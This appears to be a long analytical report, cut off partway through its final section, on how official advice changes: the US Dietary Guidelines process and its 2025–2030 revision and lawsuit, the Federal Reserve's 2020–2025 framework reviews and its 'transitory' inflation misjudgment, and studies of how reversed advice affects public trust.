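The 2020 committee used modelling to set its proposed limit on added sugars. It calculated that even someone who chose nutritious versions of every food would use 85% of their calories meeting their nutritional needs. It divided the other 15% between solid fats and added sugars in the proportions Americans eat them, which left 6% for sugars. On 2,000 calories a day, that is 30 grams of sugar, compared with 50 grams under the existing 10% limit.

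The 6% figure therefore came from a calorie budget, not from studies showing that people who eat 10% are less healthy than those who eat 6%. This helps explain why the departments found insufficient evidence for it. But the 10% limit they kept had also come from modelling in 2015, supported by studies of body weight and other outcomes.

The committee submits a scientific report, and the public can comment on it. For the latest edition, the comment period ran from December 11, 2024 to February 10, 2025, according to the Dietary Guidelines Advisory Committee page. The departments then write the Guidelines.

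### What the law leaves open

The section of the U.S. Code that governs the Guidelines requires them to reflect the preponderance of current scientific knowledge, but it doesn't mention an advisory committee. The committee dates from 1983, after critics attacked the science behind the first edition and a Senate committee called for outside review. Nine scientists reviewed the evidence, and the resulting 1985 edition gave almost the same advice as the first but was more widely accepted. In 1987 a congressional conference report directed the departments to convene such a group periodically.

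The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires such committees to be strictly advisory. The departments therefore decide where the preponderance of evidence lies, and the statutory section on the Guidelines does not require them to explain any disagreement with the committee. This gives elected officials responsibility for a policy that affects millions of meals. It also lets those officials judge whether they have met the scientific standard, unless a court agrees to review their decision.

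### Advice that the cycle has changed

The 1990, 1995 and 2000 editions advised people to get no more than 30% of their calories from fat, the target the Senate committee had set in 1977. The 2005 edition replaced this with a range of 20 to 35% and said most fat should be unsaturated. The 2015 committee recommended focusing on the type of fat instead of the total amount, because people who replace fat with refined carbohydrates don't lower their risk of heart disease. By then the Women's Health Initiative, a trial of nearly 49,000 women, had found that a lower-fat diet did not significantly reduce heart disease.

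Advice on dietary cholesterol changed more abruptly. Every edition through 2010 recommended keeping cholesterol low, but only the 2005 and 2010 editions set a numerical limit, 300 milligrams a day, which is less than two large eggs contain. The 2005 committee had concluded that LDL cholesterol, which can build up in artery walls, rises steadily as people eat more cholesterol. In 2010 the departments kept the limit but noted that the effect is smaller in people who eat little saturated fat. The 2015 committee found "no appreciable relationship" between cholesterol in food and cholesterol in the blood, and the departments dropped the limit.

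The revised guidelines removed a numerical cholesterol limit that the evidence could not support, but they did not declare cholesterol harmless. Foods high in cholesterol are often high in saturated fat, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. The 2020–2025 edition still cited the National Academies' advice to eat as little cholesterol as possible. However, someone who heard only that the limit was gone could easily conclude that the old advice had been entirely wrong.

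### Where politics entered

The 2015 committee also recommended considering the environment. It concluded that a diet with more plant foods and fewer animal foods would be healthier and do less environmental damage. In October 2015 the two departments' secretaries announced that the Guidelines were not the right place for advice on sustainability. Congress then limited the scope of the Guidelines in a spending law and ordered the National Academies to review how the departments produced them.

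The secretaries had a reasonable legal argument, since the 1990 Act asks for "nutritional and dietary information". Because they were ruling on the scope of the Guidelines, they did not have to dispute the committee's environmental evidence. In 2020, the departments refused to tighten the limits on added sugar and alcohol. Both subjects were clearly within scope, and the disagreement was about how much evidence a new limit requires.

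The National Academies published two sets of recommendations in 2017. The table shows how the departments responded to the main recommendations when preparing the 2020–2025 edition.

| Recommendation | Response |
|---|---|
| Have an outside organisation screen nominees for the committee | Declined because of time and cost |
| Publish a provisional list of members, with their conflicts of interest, for comment | Declined for privacy reasons |
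| Disclose how the departments identify and manage conflicts | Asked nominees about funding and required confidential financial reports before appointment |
| Have other scientists review the systematic reviews | Assigned two federal scientists to each review |
| Divide the committee's work among three bodies | Kept a single committee |
| Explain any departure from the committee's conclusions | Published an explanation |

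One of the three proposed bodies would have monitored new research between editions and planned across several cycles. Without it, continuity depends on the departments' staff and whoever runs the departments.

### A second scientific review

The Biden administration appointed the 2025 committee, which reported in December 2024, a month before President Trump returned to office. In 2015 and 2020, HHS and USDA rejected some of each committee's recommendations but still used its report as the main scientific basis for the Guidelines. This time they commissioned a replacement, *The Scientific Foundation for the Dietary Guidelines for Americans, 2025–2030*.

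The departments mainly objected that the committee had examined every question through a "health equity lens", which meant considering race, ethnicity, culture and income. They argued that these factors belong in policy and should not affect how scientists interpret evidence. They also accused the committee of favouring plant foods, failing to set clear limits on highly processed food and being too lenient about added sugar for children.

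The equity objection does not explain some of the most important rejections. The committee wanted to keep existing advice, older than the equity lens, to choose low-fat dairy and replace butter with vegetable oil. The departments therefore needed separate scientific reasons to reject it, and they offered some in their chapter on fats.

The departments published a table of 56 of the committee's recommendations, marking 14 as adopted, 12 as partly adopted and 30 as not adopted. The count overstates the scientific disagreement, because some of the 30 concern food-group names, consumer research or interactive tools. But nine of the 30 concern the central dispute, over the choice between plant and animal foods or between sources of fat. The departments were unusually open about what they rejected, though the table gives no reason beside each item.

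Christopher Ramsden, a physician and researcher at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), compiled the replacement, and nine outside scientists wrote the supporting reviews. It relies heavily on Ramsden's own earlier work, which recovered unpublished data from old trials of vegetable oils. The two reviews differed in other ways as well:

| | Advisory committee | Replacement review |
|---|---|---|
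| Outside scientists | 20 | 9 |
| How the departments chose them | Public call for nominations | Federal contracts |
| Time taken | About two years | Three months, according to a lawsuit |
| Public comment | On the questions and the final report | None before publication |
| Financial interests | Confidential reports before appointment | Individual disclosures published with the review |

Four of the nine disclosed financial support from beef, pork or dairy organisations. Three others disclosed roles with companies that sell products such as infant formula, supplements or low-carbohydrate foods, although some of these roles had ended. NIH had two independent scientists check each review. Their checks can catch errors in a paper, but they don't replace a committee whose members can challenge one another's choice of questions.

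### Minimally processed food as the default

The departments based the new edition on the principle that people should eat minimally processed food unless strong evidence, ideally from randomised trials, supports a more processed alternative. Like Hegsted's argument in 1977, this shifts the burden of proof. Butter is now the default, for example, and recommending soybean oil instead requires such evidence.

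The principle also lets the departments treat similar evidence differently. They discount observational studies that favour vegetable oil, on the grounds that healthier habits could explain the results. Their case against highly processed food also relies mainly on observational studies, which they acknowledge have the same weakness. They combined 27 meta-analyses and found that people who ate more highly processed food had a 15% higher risk of death and a 48% higher risk of type 2 diabetes. In short trials, people ate more calories when given highly processed food, which adds some support, but no trial has measured its effect on heart attacks or deaths.

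The line between processed and unprocessed food is also uncertain. The departments count extracted oils as highly processed, but Nova, the most widely used classification, puts them in a separate group of cooking ingredients, along with butter. Nova treats plain skimmed milk as minimally processed, so a preference for unprocessed food is no reason to choose whole milk over it.

### What the new edition recommends

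The nine-page main text of HHS and USDA's *Dietary Guidelines for Americans, 2025–2030* recommends eating 1.2 to 1.6 grams of protein per kilogram of body weight each day. For someone who weighs 70 kilograms, that is 84 to 112 grams. The amount recommended to prevent deficiency at that weight is 56 grams, and an American of that weight typically eats about 70.

The evidence for this range comes from 30 randomised trials lasting from 12 weeks to two years. People on higher-protein diets lost about 1.3 kilograms more fat and kept about 0.8 kilograms more lean tissue. Most of the trials enrolled overweight people who were cutting calories, so they are weak evidence for what everyone else should eat. They also measured body composition, although the departments say elsewhere that guidance should rely on disease and death outcomes where possible.

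The edition recommends three servings of full-fat dairy a day. The departments argue that very little evidence shows that it is harmful, and that manufacturers often add sugar, starch and emulsifiers to low-fat yogurt to replace the fat. That is a good reason to avoid sweetened yogurt, but plain low-fat yogurt doesn't have the same problem.

The departments moved close to the limit on added sugar that they had rejected in 2020. They now say that no amount of added sugar is part of a healthy diet and that a meal should contain no more than 10 grams. Three meals at that limit contain 30 grams, or 6% of the calories in a 2,000-calorie diet, although snacks could add more. The departments also dropped the daily limits on alcohol and now advise people to drink less.

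The limit on saturated fat stays at 10% of calories, the level WHO recommends. The American Heart Association advises less than 6%, according to the Center for Science in the Public Interest's *The Facts on Fat*. The departments kept the limit even though their own review found no support in randomised trials for reducing saturated fat below what Americans currently eat, which is somewhat more than 10%. They also called for more research.

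Lee Hooper and colleagues read the trials differently. In a 2020 systematic review for Cochrane, they pooled trials of eating less saturated fat and found about 17% fewer cardiovascular events but little effect on deaths. The departments excluded some of these trials, such as one in Oslo where the treated group also ate much more fish and far less hydrogenated fat. Excluding such trials is reasonable if the question is about vegetable oil alone, but it leaves less evidence for a conclusion.

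### Testing the limit on a day's menu

In a 2,000-calorie daily diet, 10% of calories is 200 calories, or about 22 grams of saturated fat. The two menus below each provide roughly 2,000 calories and 110 grams of protein, and neither contains highly processed food. The figures are typical values in grams of saturated fat.

| Food | Menu with beef, eggs and butter | Menu with fish, lentils and olive oil |
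|---|---|---|
| Whole milk (1 cup), whole-milk yogurt (¾ cup) and cheddar (1 ounce) | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| Chicken breast, 3 ounces | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Ground beef or salmon, 3 ounces | 5.7 | 2.0 |
| Two eggs or a cup of lentils | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| A tablespoon of butter or olive oil | 7.3 | 1.9 |
| Whole grains, fruit, vegetables and almonds | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Total | 33.4 | 21.3 |
| Share of calories | 15% | 9.6% |

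Both menus follow the edition's advice on protein and dairy, but only the second meets its limit on saturated fat. The dairy alone provides more than 60% of the saturated fat allowed for the day. The departments say that avoiding highly processed food will help people stay within the limit. For many Americans it would, but the first menu contains no highly processed food and still exceeds the limit by half.

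The committee's advice leaves more room for meat. The first menu falls to about 20 grams of saturated fat, even with the beef and eggs, if it uses fat-free milk and yogurt and replaces the butter with olive oil. The limit therefore doesn't rule out red meat or full-fat dairy, but it is hard to meet while eating plenty of both, and the edition never mentions this tradeoff.

School cooks face this problem because their menus must meet a legal limit on saturated fat. When Congress allowed whole milk back into schools, it exempted the fat in milk from that limit.

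### The defence and the criticism

HHS and USDA's broadest argument is that the old approach failed. Obesity and diabetes rose for decades while official advice stressed fat and cholesterol, and the departments say on their website, *Eat Real Food*, that this advice misled Americans by favouring highly processed food. The timing alone is weak evidence that the advice was to blame. The complaint about food labels is stronger, because from 1993 the FDA allowed health claims on low-fat products full of sugar and starch but denied them to plain whole-milk yogurt.

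The departments also wanted advice that people could understand. The first edition had seven guidelines and the 2005 edition had 41. The American Medical Association praised the 2025-2030 edition for highlighting highly processed food, sugary drinks and excess sodium, according to Close Concerns' *The US Department of Agriculture publishes a new dietary guideline for 2025-2030*. The American Heart Association also generally supported the edition, but warned that its advice on red meat and seasoning with salt could lead people to exceed the limits on saturated fat and sodium.

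Most critics accept the warning about processed food but object to other advice in the edition. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Dietary Guidelines for Americans 2025-2030* faults the departments for grouping meat and full-fat dairy with plant sources of fat as "healthy fats". Marion Nestle (2026), in *PCRM sues government to cancel the 2025-2030 Dietary Guidelines*, calls the protein advice unsubstantiated and points out a factual error. The edition recommends cooking with oils that contain essential fatty acids and offers beef tallow as an option, though tallow is not a source of them.

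### The lawsuit

On August 19, 2026, the Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine, which promotes plant-based diets, sued the departments in federal court in Washington. Its *Physicians Sue Government to Withdraw Dietary Guidelines for Americans* (2026) calls the nine scientists a "Secret Panel" and says eight of them had conflicts of interest. The group argues that the departments broke the Federal Advisory Committee Act by replacing the public committee's advice with that of a panel whose members they did not name until publication. Keller and Heckman's *HHS and USDA Face New Legal Challenge Over 2025-2030 Dietary Guidelines* (2026) reports that the group also relies on the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make decisions.

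The group wants the court to order the departments to withdraw the edition, stop using it in other decisions and write a new one through a lawful process. A quick ruling in the group's favor could disrupt the school-meal standards that USDA proposed in December.

Its earlier lawsuits suggest that will be difficult. In 2000 a judge agreed that the government had broken the law in handling conflicts of interest on the committee, but that year's edition remained in use until 2005. The group's challenge to the 2020–2025 edition failed in 2023. Food Dive's *Trump admin's dietary guidelines face lawsuit from doctors' group* (2026) reports that the judge found the group had no standing to sue because the Guidelines are not a final agency action, meaning a decision with direct legal consequences. The government may make the same argument again, since schools must follow USDA's regulations, not the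 Guidelines.

The new case differs because it also challenges the procedure. The outcome may depend largely on whether the nine scientists counted as a committee. The Act covers groups that give collective advice, so the departments could argue that they hired nine contractors to write separate reviews. Wallace (2026) reported on the case in *Physicians group sues USDA, HHS over Dietary Guidelines* in September, when it was new, and news outlets had reported no ruling by early December.

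### What a fixed timetable does

The five-year deadline prevents officials from leaving old advice in place simply because changing it would be embarrassing. The departments could drop the cholesterol limit in 2015 without a scandal or a new law to prompt them, because they had to publish a new edition anyway. Researchers and food companies also know from the schedule when they can make their case.

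A trial that tests whether a diet prevents heart disease can take longer than the five years between editions, so a committee may have to answer the same question again with little new evidence. The law requires a new edition but allows the departments to reissue a recommendation unchanged, though few administrations want to announce that they have nothing to add.

The timetable also fits badly with four-year presidential terms. The Biden administration chose the questions and the committee for the latest edition but left office without publishing an edition itself. The committee for the 2010 edition also worked through a change of president, starting under George W. Bush and reporting under Barack Obama, but Obama's departments used its report, though the law didn't require them to.

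Congress could require the departments to use a public committee and to give a scientific reason for each recommendation they reject. This would leave the final decision with elected officials but make it harder for them to replace a review because they dislike its conclusions. The same situation could soon recur if the departments keep to the last schedule, because the current administration would appoint the next committee in early 2028 and a new president would take office in January 2029, before that committee reports.

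## The Federal Reserve's "transitory" inflation error and its framework reviews

The Federal Reserve also reviews its strategy about every five years, though no law requires it to. Its first public review ended in August 2020 with a new strategy for dealing with inflation that was too low. A year later, inflation was more than twice the Fed's 2% target, and officials were telling the public that it would probably fade.

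### The 2020 framework

The FOMC's framework is a short public statement of how the committee interprets its legal duty to pursue maximum employment and stable prices. In *New Economic Challenges and the Fed's Monetary Policy Review*, Powell (2020) explained why the committee had rewritten it. Inflation had mostly stayed below 2% in the 2010s, even with unemployment near a 50-year low. Since 2012, policymakers had lowered their median estimate of the neutral policy rate from 4.25% to 2.5%. Starting from neutral, the Fed could cut rates by only about 2.5 points in a recession before reaching zero. If people came to expect inflation of 1.5% instead of 2%, the neutral rate would fall to 2% and the Fed would have half a point less to cut.

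The FOMC made two main changes. It would seek inflation that averaged 2% over time, so after a period below 2% it would probably aim for inflation "moderately above 2 percent for some time". It would also respond to "shortfalls" of employment from its maximum level instead of "deviations". High employment alone would no longer be a reason to raise rates, because estimates of the NAIRU had been too high for years.

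Suppose inflation runs at 1.5% for five years. A central bank with an ordinary 2% target ignores the shortfall and aims for 2% from then on. A bank that targets the average has 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 percentage points to make up, which would take five years at 2.5% or two and a half years at 3%.

The overshoot this allows depends on the averaging period. If inflation jumps to 4% in the sixth year, the average over the last two years is 2.75%, which is above the 2% target, but the average over all six is 1.9%, which is slightly below it. The Fed deliberately did not set a formula, so both readings were possible. The committee also did not promise to run inflation below 2% after a period above it. A central bank that makes up only for low inflation will average more than 2% if it misses in both directions.

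In September 2020 the FOMC also promised to keep its policy rate near zero until the economy reached maximum employment, inflation reached 2%, and inflation was on track to exceed 2% moderately for some time. Because all three conditions had to hold, high inflation alone could not trigger a rate increase.

### Five reasons for expecting inflation to fade

The personal consumption expenditures (PCE) price index, which the Fed uses for its inflation target, rose 4.2% in the year to July 2021. Core inflation, which excludes food and energy, was 3.6%. *Monetary Policy in the Time of COVID* (Powell, 2021) gave five reasons for thinking the rise was temporary. One was that most of the inflation above the 2% target came from a few categories. Durable goods such as cars and appliances contributed about one percentage point and energy another 0.8. Hotel rooms and air fares, which were recovering from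 their pandemic lows, added a few tenths.

Powell also indicated what would change the Fed's assessment, which makes it possible to check each reason against later data.

| Reason in August 2021 | What would count against it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Few categories were responsible, and averages that exclude extreme price changes were near 2% | Price rises spreading | The Cleveland Fed's median inflation rate rose from about 2.4% in August to 3.8% in December |
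| Prices of used cars and other durables were levelling off | Renewed increases | Used-car prices rose again from October |
| Pay was growing at a rate consistent with 2% inflation | Pay persistently outpacing productivity and inflation | Data published on October 29 showed record quarterly pay growth |
| Long-term inflation expectations were near 2% | A lasting rise above 2% | They stayed close to 2% |
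| Technology and global trade had held inflation down for 25 years | A reversal of those forces | They change too slowly to test in a year |

By mid-November there was evidence against the first three reasons. The fourth held up throughout, but it was a poor guide to when the Fed should act. People may expect low inflation in ten years because they trust the central bank to raise rates, so their expectations don't show that inflation will fall if the bank waits.

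Powell also argued for patience on the grounds that interest rate changes take time to affect the economy. Raising rates in response to a temporary shock would slow hiring after the shock had passed. But he warned that in the 1970s inflation had stayed high after the direct effects of energy and food shocks eased.

### From November 2021 to the peak

On November 3, 2021, the FOMC began to slow its bond purchases but still attributed high inflation largely to factors it expected to be transitory. A week later, new data showed that the consumer price index (CPI), a more familiar measure that usually shows slightly higher inflation than the PCE index, had risen 6.2% in a year. On November 30, Powell told a Senate committee that it was probably time to retire the word "transitory".

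The Fed first raised rates three and a half months later, on March 16, 2022. It wanted to finish buying bonds first, so it was still adding stimulus that winter, when CPI inflation was above 7%. By the time it raised rates, unemployment was below 4% and core PCE inflation had passed 5%, according to Employ America's *In Defense of the 2020 Fed Framework's Emphasis on Full Employment*. CPI inflation peaked at 9.1% in June.

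After officials dropped the word "transitory," they still underestimated how far rates would have to rise. In an interview published by the Mercatus Center, the economist David Beckworth pointed out that in March 2022 policymakers projected rates of only 2% to barely 3% over the next few years. By July 2023 they had raised the policy rate to a range of 5.25% to 5.5%.

### What the Taylor rule prescribed

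The Taylor rule prescribed higher rates well before March 2022. The next table applies it to the inflation and unemployment figures Powell gave in August 2021, using an r* of 0.5% (policymakers' 2.5% neutral rate minus 2% inflation) and a NAIRU of 4.1%. The calculation assumes that output is 2% below potential for each point of unemployment above the NAIRU. Official unemployment was 5.4%. An adjusted measure, which counted people who had left the labour force and corrected for misclassified workers, was 7.8%.

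| Inflation measure | Prescribed rate with 5.4% unemployment | Prescribed rate with 7.8% unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| All prices, 4.2% | 4.5% | 2.1% |
| Core, 3.6% | 3.6% | 1.2% |
| Excluding extreme price changes, about 2% | 1.2% | −1.2% |

The actual range was 0 to 0.25%. A rate that low was consistent with the rule only if the Fed used both the lowest inflation figure and the highest unemployment figure. In March 2022, core inflation was above 5% and unemployment was below 4%, and with those figures the rule prescribed a rate of more than 7%.

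This does not prove that the Fed should have set a rate of 4.5% in August 2021, because the rule reacts the same way to temporary and lasting inflation. Following it would have eliminated jobs unnecessarily if supply had recovered quickly. But the Fed could have ended its bond purchases sooner without deciding whether inflation would last. Powell already thought inflation had made enough progress to justify slowing them.

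### Wrong model or bad luck

Private forecasters made the same mistake. In August 2021 their consensus forecast for 2022 PCE inflation was 2.2%, but actual inflation was nearly 6%. Congress approved $2.8 trillion of additional relief between December 2020 and March 2021, yet the FOMC's inflation forecasts changed little between September 2020 and June 2021.

In *What Caused the U.S. Pandemic-Era Inflation?*, Bernanke and Blanchard (2023) tried to separate the causes using a model with four equations, for wages, prices, and short- and long-term inflation expectations. The model's inputs were energy prices, food prices, shortages, and the number of job vacancies per unemployed person. They measured shortages by how often Americans searched Google for the word "shortage", a measure that explained prices better than several standard measures of supply problems.

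The model implies that inflation would have stayed at about 2% or slightly more without the pandemic's shocks. Shortages were the largest source of inflation in the second quarter of 2021. Energy prices then accounted for much of the rise through mid-2022 and much of the fall afterwards. The labour market held inflation down in 2020 and early 2021. By early 2023 it was pushing inflation up, though the effect was still fairly small but growing.

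The model also helps explain why a series of temporary shocks lasted so long. Most of the effect of a single jump in energy prices, food prices or shortages disappeared in the following quarter, but energy and food prices kept rising for much of the period. A tight labour market, by contrast, raises inflation gradually. If vacancies per unemployed person rose permanently by 0.59, inflation would be about 0.7 percentage points higher after six quarters and one point higher after twelve, and would keep rising. Bernanke and Blanchard therefore concluded that policymakers were at first "more right than wrong" about the labour market, but that the Fed still had to slow the economy to return inflation to 2%. Critics such as Lawrence Summers had correctly predicted high inflation, but expected it to come mainly from wages.

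Strong demand, encouraged by government spending and low interest rates, helped cause both the shortages and the higher commodity prices, so the decomposition does not show that supply problems alone were to blame. The price equation also had to be estimated partly on pandemic data because shortages had barely varied before, so its close fit to the period is weak evidence. *Rethinking the Fed's Framework* (2025), from the free-market institute AIER, rejects the supply explanation more firmly. It argues that supply constraints, corporate greed and government spending cannot explain the size, timing or duration of the inflation, and it blames the Fed for misdiagnosing the problem and responding slowly.

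### The framework and the promise

Eggertsson and Kohn concluded in *The inflation surge of the 2020s* that the new framework and the Fed's promises about future policy contributed to the surge. They thought the framework had an inflationary bias that suited the previous two decades better than the 2020s.

Researchers disagree about which part of the framework mattered. Romer and Romer (2024), in *Did the Federal Reserve's 2020 Policy Framework Limit Its Response to Inflation?*, examined the Fed's policy documents and found that average targeting and the shortfalls rule had little impact. They put more weight on subtler changes, including a reluctance to act before inflation appeared. Cardamone, Consolvo and colleagues (2025) estimated how the Fed set rates before and after 2020 and found that it had switched from reacting to current inflation to reacting strongly to average inflation, which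 delays the response to a large rise in demand.

The second result is hard to interpret because an average rises slowly. A Fed that waited because it thought inflation was temporary, or because it had promised to wait for maximum employment, would also appear to be reacting to an average. The Romers' documents are better evidence of officials' reasons, although officials don't always state all their reasons.

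The promise probably mattered more than the averaging. In August 2021 the employment condition ruled out a rate rise regardless of inflation. Breaking the promise would also have made later promises less believable, a serious problem for a central bank that expects to return to zero rates. But other central banks were slow too. The Bank of England, which had no average target, first raised rates only three months before the Fed, and the ECB waited until July 2022.

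The benefit of an earlier rate rise would also have been limited. If rates take a year or more to have their main effect, a rise in September 2021 would have worked mostly after inflation peaked in June 2022, so it might have shortened the period of high inflation more than it lowered the peak. Announcing the rise could have helped sooner by raising long-term borrowing costs.

### Inflation fell without a deep recession

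By July 2025, PCE inflation had fallen to 2.6% and unemployment was 4.2%. Many economists had expected a recession, but none came. Some read this as partly vindicating the transitory view, because inflation fell as supply recovered, without mass unemployment. In *Review and Outlook*, Powell (2024) reported that supply constraints had returned to normal and that the labour market had cooled.

The outcome supports the original diagnosis of the causes more than it supports the original advice to wait. Inflation fell after the fastest rate increases in four decades, and nobody can observe how far it would have fallen without them. Expectations may have stayed low because the Fed eventually acted. Even a temporary burst of inflation has a lasting effect on prices. If inflation is 7% for one year and then returns to 2%, prices remain about 5% higher than they would have been if inflation had stayed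 at 2%.

### The 2025 revision

The Fed announced the results of its second review in August 2025. Powell (2025), in *Monetary Policy and the Fed's Framework Review*, said that the idea of a deliberate, moderate overshoot had "proved irrelevant", because the inflation that arrived was neither deliberate nor moderate. The FOMC dropped the average inflation target and went back to aiming for 2% without making up for past misses.

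It also removed the word "shortfalls". Powell denied that the word had committed the Fed to ignoring a tight labour market, but accepted that it had caused confusion. The new statement still allows employment to run above its estimated maximum without an automatic rate rise. It defines maximum employment as the highest level the economy can sustain with stable prices, and it calls for a "balanced approach" when the two goals conflict. The committee also stopped describing near-zero rates as a defining feature of the economy and said its strategy should work in a broad range of conditions.

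Brookings' *The Fed does listen* shows that several of these changes followed outside advice. Two former Fed economists, William English and Brian Sack, had argued that an average inflation target with no defined period did little to guide expectations and could confuse people after high inflation. But the Fed gave no new explanation of when it would use bond purchases or promises about rates, or what it had learned from using them in the pandemic. The review removed the average target, which may have done little harm, but largely did not examine the kind of promise that had tied the committee to near-zero rates.

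The Fed also excluded the 2% target from the review. Donald Kohn, a former vice chairman, thought the Fed should at least explain why 2% was the right number.

### A second energy shock

Inflation never settled at 2%. The Fed cut rates three times in late 2025, and in 2026 war in the Middle East pushed energy prices up again. Gioino reports that consumer prices rose 3.7% in the year to September. The FOMC had to decide whether to wait for the energy shock to pass, a choice similar to the one it faced in 2021, but after more than five years of above-target inflation it had less reason to expect inflation to fade.

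When the Fed raised rates in September, Kevin Warsh cited stronger growth, inflation that was not slowing fast enough and renewed geopolitical conflict. Brooks (2026), in *I Was Wrong About Kevin Warsh*, found this explanation unconvincing because oil prices had already jumped before the July meeting, when the committee held rates. Brooks thought that one-off price rises had distorted the latest inflation data, and that the Fed had really changed course because long-term bond yields rose. In Brooks's view, the Fed now had a "narrative" instead of a framework, which made abrupt changes easier.

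Harker (2026), in *The Fed Chair Picked a Side. The Committee Should Write It Down*, accepted that the Fed now put price stability first when its goals conflicted, but wanted the committee to say so in writing. The 2025 statement promises to balance the goals instead. If energy prices fall soon, the September rate rise could have its main effect after it is no longer needed, a risk Powell warned about in 2021. In October, Warsh said that higher rates were starting to work "some", but that the committee had reached no firm conclusions.

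Persistent inflation has also revived the question of whether the target should stay at 2%, which the 2025 review left out. The investor Bill Ackman has called for a 3% target. Beckworth (2026), in *Time to Give Up on the 2% Inflation Target?*, replies that nobody would trust a 3% target if the Fed had just abandoned 2% because it was hard to reach. He adds that long-term expectations remain stable, which should reduce the economic harm of bringing inflation down.

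### Warsh's five task forces

Under the existing schedule, the next framework review would come around 2030, but Warsh announced five task forces in June 2026, ten months after the last revision. In July, the Federal Reserve (2026) named their outside leaders. Two of the task forces cover communications and the Fed's bond holdings.

The task force on inflation frameworks will revisit how the Fed understands and responds to the causes of inflation. Its leaders are Greg Mankiw, a Harvard economist who once advised President George W. Bush; Thomas Sargent, whose work with Cogley showed how a discredited model can keep influencing policy; and William White, formerly of the Bank for International Settlements. They could recommend changes to the framework the FOMC adopted in 2025.

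The data task force will try to improve the quality and timeliness of economic statistics. Its leaders are the economists Raj Chetty and Kevin Murphy and the former Walmart chief executive Doug McMillon. The need was evident in August 2025, when Powell reported that statisticians had just lowered their estimates of job growth for May and June by a total of 258,000, which made the slowdown in hiring look much sharper than it had a month earlier.

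The last one, on productivity and jobs, will assess technologies such as artificial intelligence. Its leaders are the investor Marc Andreessen, Asha Sharma of Microsoft, and the economist Charles Jones, who is on leave from Stanford and working at the AI company Anthropic. All three know the technology well, but they work for companies with a financial interest in it.

Fed staff support the task forces, which operate independently and report to the FOMC. Warsh said he hoped most or all of them would finish by the end of 2026, according to Reuters. None had published findings by early December.

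### Preparing for the last crisis

The 2020 review was a careful response to the previous decade of low inflation. The Fed held 15 public events and a research conference, discussed the issues at five consecutive FOMC meetings, and won unanimous support for the result. The pandemic began before the review ended, but the committee still wrote a strategy for low inflation. The economist Christina Romer later complained that the framework hardly recognised that very high inflation was possible.

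The review schedule did not correct the error either. The FOMC changed policy at its ordinary meetings in late 2021 and 2022, while the 2020 strategy statement was still in force, and rewrote the statement more than three years later. The review's main benefit was to remove language that might have slowed the Fed's response to the next rise in inflation.

The 2025 statement avoids planning for only one kind of crisis, but it does so partly by being less specific. A promise to pursue both goals in all conditions will rarely look wrong, and it gives the public little idea of what the Fed will do. Meade (2023), commenting on Eggertsson and Kohn's paper, recommended testing the next framework against many scenarios, as regulators test banks.

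Such a test could have exposed the problem with the September 2020 promise. With inflation at 4% and unemployment well above the Fed's estimate of the NAIRU, the promise would have kept the policy rate near zero. The United States was in roughly that position in 1971, so Fed staff could have run the test without foreseeing a pandemic.

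## Public trust after official advice is reversed

An agency that reverses its advice can lose trust for several reasons. Some people distrust any advice that changes. Others resent having followed advice that was wrong, or think that a political party has taken over the agency. Most polls measure only how much people trust an agency, so their results don't separate these reasons. The remedies differ, because explaining clearly why advice changed won't strengthen weak evidence or convince people that the agency is independent.

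### Contradictory news about food

Rebekah Nagler's *Adverse outcomes associated with media exposure to contradictory nutrition messages* (2014) used an American survey to study responses to conflicting news stories about wine, fish, coffee and similar topics. Of the 631 people in the analysis, 72% reported medium or high exposure to such contradictions, according to InSight+ (2014), an Australian medical publication. Those with more exposure were more confused about what to eat and more likely to believe that nutrition scientists keep changing their minds, an attitude researchers call backlash. Nagler found signs that these beliefs lead people to doubt even advice that few experts dispute, such as exercising and eating vegetables.

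The survey questioned people only once, so it can't show whether distrust came before or after exposure to contradictions. Someone who already distrusts nutritionists may be more likely to notice and remember them. *Associations between conflicting nutrition information, nutrition confusion and backlash among consumers* (Vijaykumar, McNeill and Simpson, 2021) surveyed 676 British adults and found more backlash among people who had received contradictory information from health professionals, but less among those who had seen it on social media and health websites.

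Nagler and colleagues later ran an experiment to look for a lasting effect. In the summer of 2020 they showed American adults news stories and posts on six health topics, twice over a month. Some people saw versions in which studies or guidelines conflicted, and others saw versions without conflict. Medical Xpress (2021) reports that at least a week after the second viewing, those who had seen conflict were less receptive to advertisements for fruit and vegetables, exercise and bowel cancer screening. *Lessons learned*, from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, describes a separate experiment with 3,920 people, in which conflicting messages made participants less willing to share health information or look for more of it.

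These experiments are better evidence than the surveys, but they mostly concern sources that contradict one another, which may damage trust more than one agency reversing its own advice. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025) describes an experiment on whether red meat causes cancer. Conflicting messages lowered trust in scientists, and trust fell more when researchers or findings disagreed than when the same source changed its guidance.

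### Experiments on changed advice

Several pandemic experiments studied reversals directly, but some did not isolate the effect of the reversal itself. In an April 2020 experiment reported in *When guidance changes*, Rafkin, Shreekumar and Vautrey showed 1,900 Americans the latest official projection of COVID-19 deaths, after reminding some of them that President Trump had earlier played down the virus. Those who were reminded adjusted their own estimates less in response to the projection and reported less trust in the government. They may have been reacting to the change, to the earlier mistake or to Trump.

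Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner ran five survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans in May and June 2020. Messages that played down the uncertainty in COVID-19 projections could raise support for science-based policy in the short term, but later reversals could weaken that gain or even reduce trust in science. Because a revised projection also shows readers that the first one was wrong, this result doesn't separate the effect of the change from the effect of the error. The effect of criticism also depended on the critic's party. Dolan (2020), in *Democratic criticism of COVID-19 models — but not Republican criticism — erodes public trust*, reports that support for using the models fell by 13% among people who read a quotation in which Andrew Cuomo, a Democratic governor, played them down. Republican criticism had little negative effect, perhaps because people expected it.

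*A brief forewarning intervention overcomes negative effects of salient changes* (Gretton, Meyers and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment that did not involve politicians. Some participants read that pandemic advice had changed, and others read that it had stayed the same. For example, one group read that officials had once advised against masks and now recommended them, while the other read that officials had recommended masks months ago and still did. Both descriptions were accurate, because the advice on masks had changed early in the pandemic and then stayed the same.

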